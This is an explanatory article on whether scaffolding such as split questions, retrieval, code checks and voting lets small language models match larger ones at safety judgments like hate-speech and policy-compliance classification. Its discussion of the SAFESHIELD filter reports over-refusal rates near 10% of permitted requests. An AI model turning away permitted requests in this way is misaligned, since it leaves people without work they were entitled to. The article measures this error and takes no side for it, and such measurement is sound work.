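# Structured scaffolding as a substitute for model scale in safety-relevant judgments

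## What are a scaffold, a small model and a safety-relevant judgment?

A scaffold is everything around a language model that shapes what the model receives and what happens to its output: the prompt, the documents that software fetches, the tools the model can use and the checks on its answers. Structured scaffolding as a substitute for model scale is the idea that a small model in a good scaffold can do work that would otherwise need a much larger one. Here that work is making safety-relevant judgments, such as whether a text is harmful or a program unsafe. Large models tend to be better at this, but they cost more, and most run on another company's servers, where an organisation may not want to send its private messages.

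A hypothetical software company runs a model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) on a machine in its own office. Clause 7 of its security policy forbids staff to send outsiders details of an unpatched flaw until 90 days after the supplier of the faulty product learned of it. The supplier learned of one such flaw on 3 September. On 27 November, an engineer writes to a friend at another firm and explains how a malformed file crashes the product. The model has to judge whether the message breaks the policy.

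With a bare prompt, the model gets the message, the date in September and a request for a yes or no. In that single reply, it has to work out what the policy says, whether the message gives usable detail, who the friend works for and how many days lie between two dates. Someone could paste in the whole policy handbook, but then the model would also have to find the relevant clause.

A scaffold takes over the search for the clause and the arithmetic, and leaves the same model to read the message. A search over the handbook finds clause 7 and adds its text to the prompt. Software then prompts the model with two separate questions: does the message describe the flaw well enough for a reader to use it, and does the recipient work elsewhere? The model answers yes to both. A line of code subtracts the dates and gets 85 days. A fixed rule returns "breach" when both answers are yes and the count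 is under 90. If the model misjudges how usable the detail is, the verdict will still be wrong.

### Three kinds of scaffolding, and fine-tuning

Many papers say "harness" instead of "scaffold". *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, treats the two words as near-synonyms but distinguishes them from an "evaluation harness", the software that runs an agent through a set of test tasks. Some definitions are broader than others. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) defines a scaffold as something that calls a fixed model repeatedly and chooses later queries based on earlier answers, while *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) includes all code, configuration and logic outside the model. By the broader definition, even a plain prompt has a small scaffold around it, and *Harnessing LLMs for Reliable Academic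 Supervision* (2026) describes prompt-and-response as a trivial harness. The line between a bare model (one plain prompt, no further help) and a scaffolded one is therefore partly a convention, so it is worth checking what the "bare" prompt in a given experiment already contains.

Decomposition splits one judgment into smaller questions and combines the answers. In *To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026), models answer separately whether a text targets people for their identity and whether it is abusive. On three of the paper's four datasets, a text counts as hate only if both answers are yes. Retrieval fetches documents, policy text or past cases and adds them to the model's input. Clause 7 is one example. Another is the system in *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026), which looks up similar labelled requests before the model classifies a new one. A symbolic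 check uses code, fixed rules or a logic solver for a step, as with the 85 days. Working systems usually combine all three methods.

Fine-tuning, unlike scaffolding, changes a model's parameters, or weights, by continuing its training on examples of the task. In *Punching Above Their Weight*, Sood and Savelka (2026) fine-tuned a model with 0.6 billion parameters on HellaSwag, a test of picking the most likely ending to a short description. The model's accuracy rose from 36% to 81%. If an experiment introduces fine-tuning and a scaffold together, the results cannot show which of them helped.

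In practice, scaffolding and training are not always separate. Zhou and colleagues do not change the weights of their backbone (the model inside the scaffold), but their input filter includes Llama Prompt Guard 2, a separate model trained to detect attempts at manipulation. Some of the system's benefit may therefore come from the filter's training rather than from the scaffold's structure.

### What counts as small

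The usual measure of scale is the number of parameters. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, the largest open model at its release in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). That is 700 times as many as the model in the office has.

A model's total size can mislead, because many models use only some of their parameters on each token (a word or a piece of one). Google's *Gemma 4* describes a model with 26 billion parameters, of which 3.8 billion are active for each token. It needs the memory of a 26-billion-parameter model but does about as much arithmetic per token as a 4-billion-parameter one.

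Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, is another measure of scale. It is commonly approximated as six times the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on 30 trillion tokens took about 7 × 10²³ operations, ten times as many as the same design trained on 3 trillion, so two models of the same size can differ a lot in training compute. Outsiders often know none of these figures for the largest commercial models. Paschalides and colleagues compare small models with GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol, and list the make-up of both as undisclosed. The description of those two as "much larger" is therefore an inference, though a safe one.

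"Small" has no agreed upper limit. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) defines a small model as one that fits on a common consumer device and responds fast enough for one user, which in 2025 covered most models under 10 billion parameters. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, sets the limit at about 20 billion. Sood and Savelka found limits of 5, 9 and 30 billion in different papers. They put models below 3 billion in a separate "tiny" class because a 4-billion-parameter model, at the usual 16 bits per parameter, fills about 8 gigabytes, which is all the memory of many phones and laptop graphics cards. Product names are an unreliable guide to size. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* reports that one recent model with "Small" in its name has 276 billion parameters.

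For late 2026, it is sensible to call a model small if it has under about 10 billion total parameters. That range covers the small backbones that Paschalides and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues tested. It also fits *Mingbird* (2026), a study of scaffolds on ordinary Windows machines, which treats 2 and 4 billion parameters as the sizes people would deploy and uses 12 and 35 billion only as controls. The 4-billion size is popular, with about 91 million combined downloads for two versions of Qwen3-4B by May 2026, according to *The ATOM Report* (2026). Models with around 30 billion parameters form a middle tier that a good consumer graphics card can run in compressed form.

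### Judging and acting

In this field, a judge is a model or system that gives a verdict on a text, claim, action or piece of code. Safety-relevant verdicts are of four kinds: whether content is harmful, whether a source supports a claim, whether a message or action complies with a rule, and whether code is unsafe.

These judgments differ in what makes a verdict correct. Attacking code can often settle whether it is unsafe, but whether a text is hateful depends on whose definition applies. One dataset that Paschalides and colleagues use excludes attacks on people solely for being male, white or heterosexual, while another counts hostility towards any innate characteristic. A judge can follow its written policy faithfully and still be marked wrong because the people who labelled the data interpreted the policy differently.

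Judging is also distinct from acting. Refusing a request or deleting a file is an act, and a system can reach a correct verdict without acting safely. Zhou and colleagues tested this with 200 harmful and 200 benign prompts. When a rejection by the input filter stopped all further processing, their system intercepted 81.5% of the harmful prompts. When the filter made and recorded the same decisions but the software continued processing after a rejection, interception fell to 54.0%. Over-refusal, the share of permitted requests that the system turned away, was similar in both runs (10.0% and 9.5%).

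### Counting the errors

In their main comparison on those 400 prompts, the bare 4-billion-parameter model refused 69.0% of the harmful ones and let through 98.5% of the benign ones. In the scaffold the figures were 88.0% and 89.5%. (The bare model was acting here, by refusing or complying, and nobody asked it for a verdict.) To see what such figures mean, take 100 messages of which 20 break a policy, with rates close to those:

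| | Breaks the policy (20) | Permitted (80) |
|---|---|---|
| Bare model flags | 14 | 1 |
| Bare model passes | 6 | 79 |
| Scaffolded model flags | 18 | 8 |
| Scaffolded model passes | 2 | 72 |

Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of real violations that the judge flags. The bare model flags 14 of 20 (70%), and the scaffolded model flags 18 (90%). Specificity is the share of permitted messages that the judge passes, and it falls from 99% to 90% with the scaffold. Precision is the share of flags that are correct. It falls from 14 of 15 (93%) to 18 of 26 (69%), so nearly one in three flags that a human reviewer sees is a false alarm, up from one in fifteen.

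F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either is low. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for violations and the F1 for permitted messages. The bare model scores 0.80 on violations and 0.96 on permitted messages, for a macro-F1 of 0.88. The scaffolded model scores 0.78 and 0.94, for a macro-F1 of 0.86.

So the scaffold catches four more violations but raises seven more false alarms, which slightly lowers its accuracy. In Zhou and colleagues' test, overall accuracy rose from 83.75% to 88.75% because half of the prompts were harmful. At the rates they report, the scaffold improves accuracy only when more than about 32% of the traffic is harmful, and the harmful share of most real traffic is far lower. The scaffold may still be worth using, since a missed violation may be far worse than a false alarm, but a buyer can learn very little from a single accuracy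 figure without knowing the mix of cases behind it.

Macro-F1 is popular because it gives low scores to judges that label nearly everything the same way. A judge that passes everything would be 80% accurate on the table above but have a macro-F1 of only 0.44. On one set of social media comments that Paschalides and colleagues use, labelling everything "non-hate" gives a macro-F1 of 0.431. A 2-billion-parameter model scored only 0.220 because it labelled almost everything as hate. Macro-F1 doesn't show which kind of error changed, which is usually what people need to know about a safety judge.

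### What it takes to match a larger model

A finding of "no significant difference" between two systems doesn't show that they are equally good, though researchers often leave readers to conclude this. Small tests often miss real differences. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, calculated that a test with 500 cases per group would detect a drop of about 5.8 percentage points 80% of the time. A test of that size would usually miss a real drop of 3 points.

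To claim that two systems match, researchers must set an equivalence margin Δ in advance, the largest difference in scores that would not matter, and then show that the true difference d is smaller than Δ in either direction. The standard procedure uses two one-sided tests. It assumes that the systems differ by at least Δ unless the data rule out both d ≤ −Δ and d ≥ Δ. At the usual 5% level, the data do so if the 90% confidence interval for d lies wholly between −Δ and Δ.

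Gringras compared six large models with and without scaffolds, after registering a margin of 2 points within which a difference in safety score would count as equivalent to zero. One scaffold, a loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and tool calls, lowered the pooled safety score by 0.8 points. The drop was statistically significant, so it is probably real, but it was also equivalent to zero within the margin, so it is too small to matter by that standard.

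This requires more data than most tests of judges have. If two judges each score 90% on separate sets of 200 cases, the interval around their difference is about 5 points either way, which is too wide to show that they match within 2 points. Showing that would take roughly 1,200 cases each, even if their scores were identical. Running both judges on the same cases usually reduces the number needed, because they tend to share errors. Choosing the margin means deciding how much harm is acceptable. For an organisation that screens 10,000 messages a day, 100 of them violations, losing 2 points of sensitivity means two more missed violations a day, and losing 2 points of specificity means 198 more false alarms. It therefore makes sense to set the two margins separately.

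The claim that scaffolding replaces scale can mean three different things, depending on what the small model is supposed to match.

The easiest claim to support is that a small model with a scaffold beats a large model without one. Paschalides and colleagues tested this on HateXplain, a set of posts from Twitter and Gab. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 scored 0.695 with decomposed questions, while GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.677 with a single question. But GPT-6 Sol scored 0.776 with a single question, so the result depends on the choice of large model. The comparison also leaves the large model without a scaffold, which its owner could have added.

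It is harder to show that a small model matches a large one when both have the scaffold. On the comments where the 2-billion-parameter model did so badly, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.681 with decomposition and GPT-6 Sol scored 0.683 with the same decomposition. These scores are close, but nobody had set a margin for what counts as a match. The 4-billion-parameter model also scored 0.719 when it answered one direct question, so the decomposition was not what brought it level with GPT-6 Sol. A fair test needs results for both the small and the large model, each with and without the scaffold. If the scaffold improves both equally, the gap stays the same. Some evidence suggests that weaker models gain more. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had strong models write scaffolds for weaker ones, on questions about what characters in a story believe or want, and GPT-5.4-mini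 gained more than the already stronger Gemini-3.5-flash.

The claim that matters most to a buyer is that a small model with a scaffold can match a larger model at the same cost. A scaffold makes extra calls, and the arithmetic per token grows roughly with the number of active parameters, so ten passes of a 4-billion-parameter model over a text take about as much computation as one pass of a model with 40 billion active parameters. In the hate-speech tests, decomposition raised the 4-billion-parameter model's median time per decision from 184 to 344 milliseconds. *Mingbird* fixes the budget across the conditions it compares, which few studies do. That budget still excludes the work of writing the questions and rules, and of rewriting them when clause 7 changes.

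## Why might structure make up for a smaller model?

A scaffold can reduce how much a model has to handle in each call, supply knowledge that the weights lack, use code for steps that must be exact, and average out random errors over several calls. A small model could plausibly gain more from this than a large one, because it makes more of the errors that structure can prevent.

### Less to deal with in each call

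With a bare prompt, the model in the office has to do everything in one reply, and a mistake in one part can spoil the rest. The Towers of Hanoi puzzle shows how much this can matter. A player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Twenty discs take just over a million moves. In 2025, leading models that wrote out the whole solution in one run usually managed five or six discs and failed beyond that. A model that averages one mistake per 1,000 moves has only a 37% chance of making the first 1,000 without a mistake.

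Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, made separate calls for every move, each containing only the strategy, the current position and the previous move. The error rate per move hardly changed as the number of discs grew. With a vote on each move, GPT-4.1 mini, a relatively small model, completed the twenty-disc puzzle without a mistake. The puzzle suits this method unusually well because the prompt supplies a correct strategy and each move has one right answer.

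Malaquias et al. (2026) similarly argue in *Prosa* that a judge giving a single overall score must weigh many things at once, which takes a strong model, while a verdict on one criterion is simpler. *SESSE* (2026) adds that a person or a second model can re-check one small answer without redoing the whole judgment.

### More questions, more chances to be wrong

Suppose a text is harmful only when two conditions both hold, and a model detects each condition 90% of the time, independently. It catches 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of harmful texts. With five conditions, it catches 0.9⁵ = 59%. A judge that catches 90% with one direct question does better in both cases. To match that judge, the model would have to detect each condition 94.9% of the time when there are two, or 97.9% when there are five.

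The same multiplication reduces false alarms. The table assumes that the model also answers yes 10% of the time when a condition does not hold. An AND rule flags a text if every answer is yes, and an OR rule flags it if at least one answer is yes.

| Share of texts flagged | 2 questions | 5 questions |
|---|---|---|
| AND rule, every condition holds | 81% | 59% |
| AND rule, all but one hold | 9% | 7% |
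| AND rule, none holds | 1% | 0.001% |
| OR rule, exactly one holds | 91% | 93% |
| OR rule, none holds | 19% | 41% |

An AND rule accepts more misses in return for fewer false alarms, and an OR rule does the reverse. In hate-speech tests by Paschalides and colleagues, AND rules corrected 1,255 false positives for one model but cut another's recall from 0.76 to 0.17. An AND rule prevents fewer false alarms than it first seems to, because the permitted texts most likely to be wrongly flagged, such as abuse unrelated to anyone's identity, often closely resemble prohibited ones.

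A policy usually specifies which rule applies. Clause 7 is an AND rule, so a breach must meet all three conditions: usable detail, an outside recipient and fewer than 90 days. If the model judged each condition correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, it would catch 73% of breaches. Code that always counts the days correctly would raise that to 81%.

### Knowledge in documents instead of weights

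*Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models* (Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues, 2025) proves by counting that a model's weights can store only a limited number of unrelated facts. A model with P parameters of b bits each has at most 2^(bP) possible settings, and it needs a different setting for every set of facts it might have to learn. The number of parameters must therefore grow in proportion to the number of unrelated facts. A birth date with 16,800 possible values takes about 14 bits. Earlier experiments suggest that models store about 2 bits per parameter, so a 4-billion-parameter model could hold at most about 570 million such dates, and only if it stored nothing else.

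A model that queries a database avoids this limit. Houliston and colleagues constructed such a model, whose size depends on the number of kinds of fact (such as birth dates and addresses) and not on the number of people in the database. They also trained tiny models from scratch. The models that memorised facts needed more parameters each time the number of facts increased, while those that learned to look facts up needed hardly any more after about 1,000 facts.

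REALM and RAG, both from 2020, gave language models passages retrieved from a collection of documents, and in 2022 RETRO matched larger models by drawing on a very large store of text. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied how the benefit of retrieval varies with model size in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*. They trained models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters and gave them retrieved passages. Retrieval raised the probability of the correct answer more for the smaller models, but it raised accuracy, which depends on the correct answer being more probable than the alternatives, more for the larger ones. Accuracy is more relevant to a judge, which has to choose a verdict, so the results suggest that retrieval can widen the gap between small and large models. All of the models tested were small, though, so the pattern may not extend to the largest models.

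The small model also has to use what the search returns. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, Pandey (2026) gave models passages chosen because they contained the answer's wording. A 7-billion-parameter model got only 14.6% right on questions it could not answer alone. It also failed 42% of the questions it had answered correctly without a passage. These figures probably exaggerate the problem, because a passage with the answer's wording doesn't necessarily answer the question, and the scoring rejected correct answers with extra words. But counting those and partial matches raises 14.6% only to about 21%. The models were also older and compressed to 4 bits per parameter.

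On multiple-choice questions about public health, by contrast, *Healthier LLMs* (2026) reports that small and medium models with good retrieval beat a larger model without it. The smaller models did best with three to five passages, and their performance dropped more when the search ranked the passages badly. In the office, no model has memorised clause 7, so a large judge needs the search as much as a small one does. Retrieval is more likely to replace scale for public knowledge that a larger model would have memorised, such as slang or known software flaws.

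### Exact steps in code

In 2022 and 2023, PAL and Program-of-Thoughts had models translate a problem into a program and left the calculation to a Python interpreter. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) makes a broader argument that also covers search engines, checkers and external memory: for any fixed limit on how much a model writes, some problems are too long to work through in words but can be solved with a tool. *T1* (2025) proves a very simple case. A model that can call a tool to check whether a + b = c doesn't need to memorise any sums, so its size stops mattering for that step.

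If code computes y = H(x), the output does not depend on the model, so every model gets the same y. *Decompose, Don't Expand* (Gowda, 2026) calls this "parity by construction". Gowda tested nine models, from one with 0.5 billion parameters to Claude Fable 5.1, on turning plain-English requests into edits of a 3D scene. When the models did the whole task, the smallest picked the right objects 5% of the time and the best 68%. When code picked the objects, eight of the nine scored 91%.

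Structure can make models' scores equal without improving all of them. When code also took over the choice of operation (move, delete and so on), all nine models scored 86%. The smallest had previously scored 9%, but Fable, the strongest, had scored 100%, so part of the gap closed because the code made mistakes that Fable did not. The models still had to name unlabelled parts from their descriptions throughout, and their scores on that task still ranged from 67% to 100%, though on only nine cases.

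### Averaging out random errors

The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that a majority of independent voters, each right more often than not, is more reliable than any one of them, and approaches certainty as their number grows. For five judges that are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right when three, four or five of them are:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

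So the majority is right about 84% of the time. If each judge were right only 40% of the time, the majority would be right 32% of the time, which is worse than a single judge.

Meyerson and colleagues used a stricter vote, sampling until one answer led by k votes. If each call is right with probability p and there is one rival answer, the right answer wins with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k). At p = 0.7 and k = 3, that is 93%. At p = 0.999 and the same k, the chance of any error in a million moves is about one in a thousand. This worked because the model's mistakes were close to random. In two runs over the same 10,000 moves, it never got the same move wrong in both.

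A judge's mistakes may be far less random, since a model that misreads a sarcastic message once will probably misread it again. A model can be 70% accurate because it has a 70% chance of being right on every case, or because it is always right on 70% of cases and always wrong on the rest. Calling the model five times helps only in the first situation.

Now suppose that the five judges err independently half the time and all give the same answer the other half. Their combined accuracy is 0.5 × 0.837 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 77%, which keeps only half the improvement over a single judge that full independence would give. Even an unlimited number of such judges could not exceed 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 85%.

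### How much error do models share?

Different models often fail on the same cases, so combining their judgments can add little accuracy. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. This is close to checking whether a source supports a claim. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. A majority vote of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time.

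Kohli converts the average correlation between the judges' errors, φ, into a number of effective votes, k/(1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of judges. With φ = 0.391, Kohli's nine judges count as 2.2 votes. In the invented example with the half-shared draw, φ is 0.5 and five judges count as 1.7 votes. Some of the shared "errors" in Kohli's data may be reasonable readings, because the correct label was the majority view of 100 people and the sample included many items that divided them. But even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

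Other studies also find that models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) finds a correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models agree more on wrong answers when they come from the same developer, and when they are more accurate.

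For two judges, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an exact formula. If they wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept the same false claim at the rate

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

With p₁ = p₂ = 0.1, two independent judges are both wrong 1% of the time. At ρ = 0.25, about what the paper measures between models' text answers, the rate is 3.3%. The same formula applies to two questions under an AND rule, but there shared errors help slightly. If the model tends to miss both conditions in the same texts, fewer texts go undetected because of a single miss, and detection rises from 81% to 83%.

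Mixing model families helped less than expected. In one set of tests that read the models' internal states, it cut the correlation ρ from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading those states, joint acceptance rose slightly. The error rates p₁ and p₂ matter as much as ρ, so a more accurate second judge may help more than a less related one.

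### Four conditions for a scaffold to work

For splitting a judgment to help, the parts must be easier than the whole by enough to offset their number. With k independent conditions under an AND rule, the detection rate on each must exceed the k-th root of the detection rate on the whole. A developer can check this by labelling the parts as well as the verdicts. If the model is no better at "does this target a group?" than at "is this hateful?", splitting the judgment will probably miss more violations than it newly catches. How the task is split also matters. *Recursive Language Models* (2025), in which models divide up long inputs for themselves, finds that the first attempt at a division strongly affects the result. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) compares checking an answer claim by claim with applying one rubric to the whole answer. The single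 rubric was 1.75 to 7 points more accurate on questions with long lists of answers, but on another dataset the claim-by-claim method was at least as good for every judge.

Voting works only when the judges make different errors. The share of labelled cases on which every judge fails is direct evidence of shared errors. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) calls this share β and points out that no scheme for choosing among the judges' answers can score above 1 − β. On one set of mathematics problems, β was 5.2%. Voting can still fail when β is low. In the Colombian vote, the right answer was nearly always among the judges' answers but was often outvoted.

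Gorbett and colleagues also offer a partial check that needs no labels. They ask each judge about a claim and its opposite, such as "the recipient works here" and "the recipient works elsewhere". If two judges accept both statements, they certainly share an error. The check misses cases where both judges confidently choose the wrong side.

The rule that combines the answers also has to be right. If clause 7 had an exception for messages that the legal department approved, and the rule left it out, three correct answers could still produce a false alarm. People can test a rule by supplying the correct answer to every question, so that any remaining wrong verdict must come from the rule. Errors in code are especially harmful because they repeat on every similar case. In the scaffold-writing experiment of Qian and colleagues, one faulty rule could shift accuracy by tens of points.

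Finally, the model must reply in a form that the software can read. When the smallest model in Gowda's tests had to compose the whole command, 51 of its 88 results contained no readable operation. That number fell to zero when code supplied most of the command. Forcing replies into a fixed format lowered the overall scores of all four models tested that way by 1 to 7 points, so it is not a reliable fix. Better reasoning doesn't always improve format control either. *Select-Then-Decompose* (2025) found that 14-billion-parameter models trained for reasoning produced more invalid plans than ordinary ones. Meyerson and colleagues discarded badly formatted replies and asked again, because such replies were more often wrong and repairing them left more shared errors. Evaluators need to count a safety judge's unreadable replies separately from its wrong verdicts, because if the software treats an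 unreadable reply as "no", every format failure on a harmful text becomes a missed violation.

### Judgments that may not divide

All this assumes that the answers to smaller questions contain enough information to settle the verdict. There is good reason to doubt this for judgments that depend on context, intent or tone. The message "Lovely photos of your daughter's school" is kind from a grandparent but a threat from a stranger whom the recipient has just reported to the police. It contains no threatening words, abuse or demands, so a checklist of those features would pass it in either case. A developer could add the question "given their history, would the recipient take this as a threat?", but that repeats the original judgment and is just as hard for a small model.

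Even good questions lose information when the answers are only yes or no. Suppose 20% of messages are harmful, and each of three independent cues doubles the odds of harm. One cue raises the probability from 20% to 33%, so a judge that looks at any cue alone would reasonably say no. All three together raise it to 67%, but three separate noes lead to the wrong verdict, whatever rule combines them.

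People can also disagree about which reply is better even when they agree on how the replies differ. In one case in *JudgeProfile* (2026), seven people compared two replies from an AI system. All seven found the first more cautious and the second more direct, but two preferred the first and five the second. A scaffold could settle such cases by fixing how much weight caution gets relative to directness. The scaffold's author would then have made that judgment before anyone had seen the cases.

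Defenders of decomposition have a partial answer. The scaffold can keep more of the information by passing on probabilities instead of yes or no, or by giving the component answers to a model that reads the whole text and decides. But a model that makes the final decision again has to weigh everything together, which is the step that Malaquias et al. say needs a strong judge. The disagreement is therefore about whether someone can write a rule for that weighing.

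People can test without running a model whether the component questions for a particular policy leave out anything that matters to the verdict. One group answers the questions, and a second group sees only those answers and tries to reach the same verdict as readers of the full text. Where the second group fails, the questions have left out something that mattered, and a larger model answering the same questions would not recover it.

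## Does splitting a judgment into smaller questions close the gap?

It usually does not. In a large controlled test on hate speech, splitting the judgment made models worse more often than better, and a 4-billion-parameter model stayed about as far behind the strongest large model as before. Scaffolds that do more than split up a definition have better results, but they use several times as much compute as one direct question, and some also rely on fine-tuning.

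### The hate-speech test

In HateDecide, an evaluation by Paschalides and colleagues, each model judged every text twice, once by choosing directly between "hate" and "non-hate" and once by answering two or three smaller questions. Both prompts contained the definition, the rule and an explanation of every question, so they differed only in what the model was asked to answer.

Six of the ten set-ups were decision models, which score each answer on a permitted list and pick one, but write no text. Jev is a commercial service of undisclosed size, and Laya is built on a text encoder. Decider is a 2-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for such choices, and Bespoke-Nimble is a similar model with 9 billion parameters. The other two decision models were ordinary Qwen3.5 models with 2 and 4 billion parameters, from which a program reads the probability of each permitted answer. The remaining four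 set-ups were CoPE (a 9-billion-parameter model trained to apply written policies), the older classifier BART, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol.

The 12,975 texts came from four datasets: Dynamic (texts that people wrote to fool classifiers), MHS (comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter), HateXplain, and HateCheck (constructed cases such as threats and counter-speech).

On MHS, the rule is "targeting AND abuse": a comment counts as hate only if it attacks someone because of an innate characteristic and is hostile or malicious. The invented comment "That referee is a cheating idiot" is hostile but doesn't target an innate characteristic, so the rule returns "non-hate", even if the model would have called the comment hateful when asked directly. But "Her sort ruin every street they move to" names no group, so a weak model may answer no to the targeting question, and the rule then wrongly returns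 "non-hate".

Across Dynamic, MHS and HateXplain, decomposition significantly improved macro-F1 in 6 of 30 comparisons and significantly lowered it in 11. The other 13 were inconclusive. On HateCheck, it lowered the score in 3 of 10 comparisons and raised it in none. Decomposition did not significantly improve either GPT model's score on any dataset.

The table shows macro-F1 for the two ordinary Qwen models and for GPT-6 Sol, with one direct question and with the split version.

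| | 2B direct | 2B split | 4B direct | 4B split | Sol direct | Sol split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic | 0.479 | 0.534 | 0.674 | 0.655 | 0.897 | 0.895 |
| MHS | 0.220 | 0.578 | 0.719 | 0.681 | 0.682 | 0.683 |
| HateXplain | 0.416 | 0.456 | 0.688 | 0.695 | 0.776 | 0.720 |
| HateCheck | 0.483 | 0.411 | 0.782 | 0.754 | 0.976 | 0.978 |

Splitting the judgment widened the gap between the 4-billion-parameter model and Sol on Dynamic and HateCheck. On HateXplain the gap shrank from 8.8 points to 2.5, but almost entirely because Sol got worse. Anyone using Sol would have kept the direct question. If each model uses whichever version it does better with, the smaller model trails by 22 points on Dynamic, 8 on HateXplain and 20 on HateCheck, about the same as with the direct question. On MHS the smaller model was already ahead without splitting.

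### The two extremes

The largest gain and the largest loss both came from 2-billion-parameter models. On MHS, the ordinary 2-billion-parameter Qwen, which had called almost everything hateful when asked directly, gained 35.8 points. In 96% of the 1,255 false alarms that splitting corrected, the model still judged the comment abusive but answered no to the second question, whether it targeted anyone's identity, as with the referee. Its new score of 0.578 was still far below the 0.801 that Decider, a model of the same size, reached with one direct question. Decider beat both GPT models on that dataset by about 12 points, so training helped more than splitting did.

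On HateCheck, Decider lost 34.0 points as its recall fell from 0.76 to 0.17, or about 1,500 more misses among 2,563 hateful texts. Nobody had labelled the correct answers to the two questions, so Paschalides and colleagues could not tell which answers were wrong. The wording may have contributed. The rule requires both answers to concern the same target, but a local model answers the second question in a separate call, without seeing which target its first answer referred to. However, the other small local models were given the same wording, and none lost more than 7.2 points.

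A single question can cause most of the drop in recall. The rule for Dynamic also requires that the author intended the abuse. Laya's recall on Dynamic fell from 0.55 to 0.28, most often because it answered that the abuse in a hateful text was not intentional.

### A different threshold often does as well

Requiring two yeses makes a decision model less likely to choose "hate". A developer can do the same thing much more simply by raising the cut-off that the model's score for "hate" must exceed, which is normally 0.5.

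Paschalides and colleagues compared decomposition with a direct question whose cut-off had been adjusted, using Jev, Laya and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen on three datasets. They chose the best cut-off on 200 labelled texts and applied it to the test set. Decomposition did significantly better than the adjusted direct question in only one of nine cases, and significantly worse in three. On Dynamic, the Qwen model scored 0.674 with the ordinary cut-off, 0.655 with decomposition and 0.718 with the new cut-off. A good part of the apparent improvement in judgment from decomposition is therefore probably just a change in how readily the model answers yes. They did not run this control on the 2-billion-parameter model with the 35.8-point gain, where it would have been most interesting.

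The adjustment needs labelled examples, which a team with a new policy doesn't have. Such a team can't rely on the definition alone either. Adding a dataset's own definition to the direct prompt changed up to 28% of a model's verdicts, but the change significantly improved agreement with the labels in 8 of 28 comparisons and significantly reduced it in another 8.

### Do models answer the question they get?

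Splitting a judgment assumes that a model asked about one aspect of a text will judge only that aspect. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026) tested this on four models, from Qwen2.5-7B to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It asked them separately about offensive wording, harmful intent and usable instructions, then examined texts for which two of these questions have different correct answers.

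A message asking how to kill a person and get away with it expresses harmful intent but contains no instructions. Llama-3.1-70B marked it unsafe on both counts. When the correct answers for intent and instructions differed, no model got both right more than 53% of the time on any dataset, and on a set of real chatbot conversations, models got both right 6% to 17% of the time. The correct answers are approximate because they come from another model's scores and fixed cut-offs, but the majority view of five people matched them 82% to 98% of the time on a sample of 200 texts.

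If a model answers "is this bad?" regardless of which question it is asked, combining its answers with an AND rule doesn't help, because the answers are the same. The larger models had this problem too, so using a larger model won't necessarily fix it.

Some component questions are much easier than others. On HateCheck, all six decision models scored a macro-F1 above 0.92 at identifying which group a text mentions. None scored above 0.70 at determining whether abuse was aimed at a whole group or one person, and on Dynamic, none scored above 0.54 at identifying the type of abuse. A rule that depends on the type of abuse therefore relies on a judgment these models make poorly.

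### Checklists and what they contain

A checklist splits a judgment further, into perhaps ten yes-or-no checks, all of which a text must pass. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested how much the result depends on the checks and how much on the model that applies them. In their main task, an AI agent inspects an invented company's cloud accounts and reports the security problems. The researchers planted the problems, so they knew which reports were correct.

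Six checks written by a person for each environment passed about 96% of the correct reports and rejected every flawed one. Twelve checks written by Claude Opus 5.5 also rejected every flawed report, but passed only about 4% of the correct ones. Most of the generated checks that failed correct reports were for things the task didn't require, such as advice on how to fix the problem. Switching the judge between Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus 5.5 changed these pass rates by only a few points.

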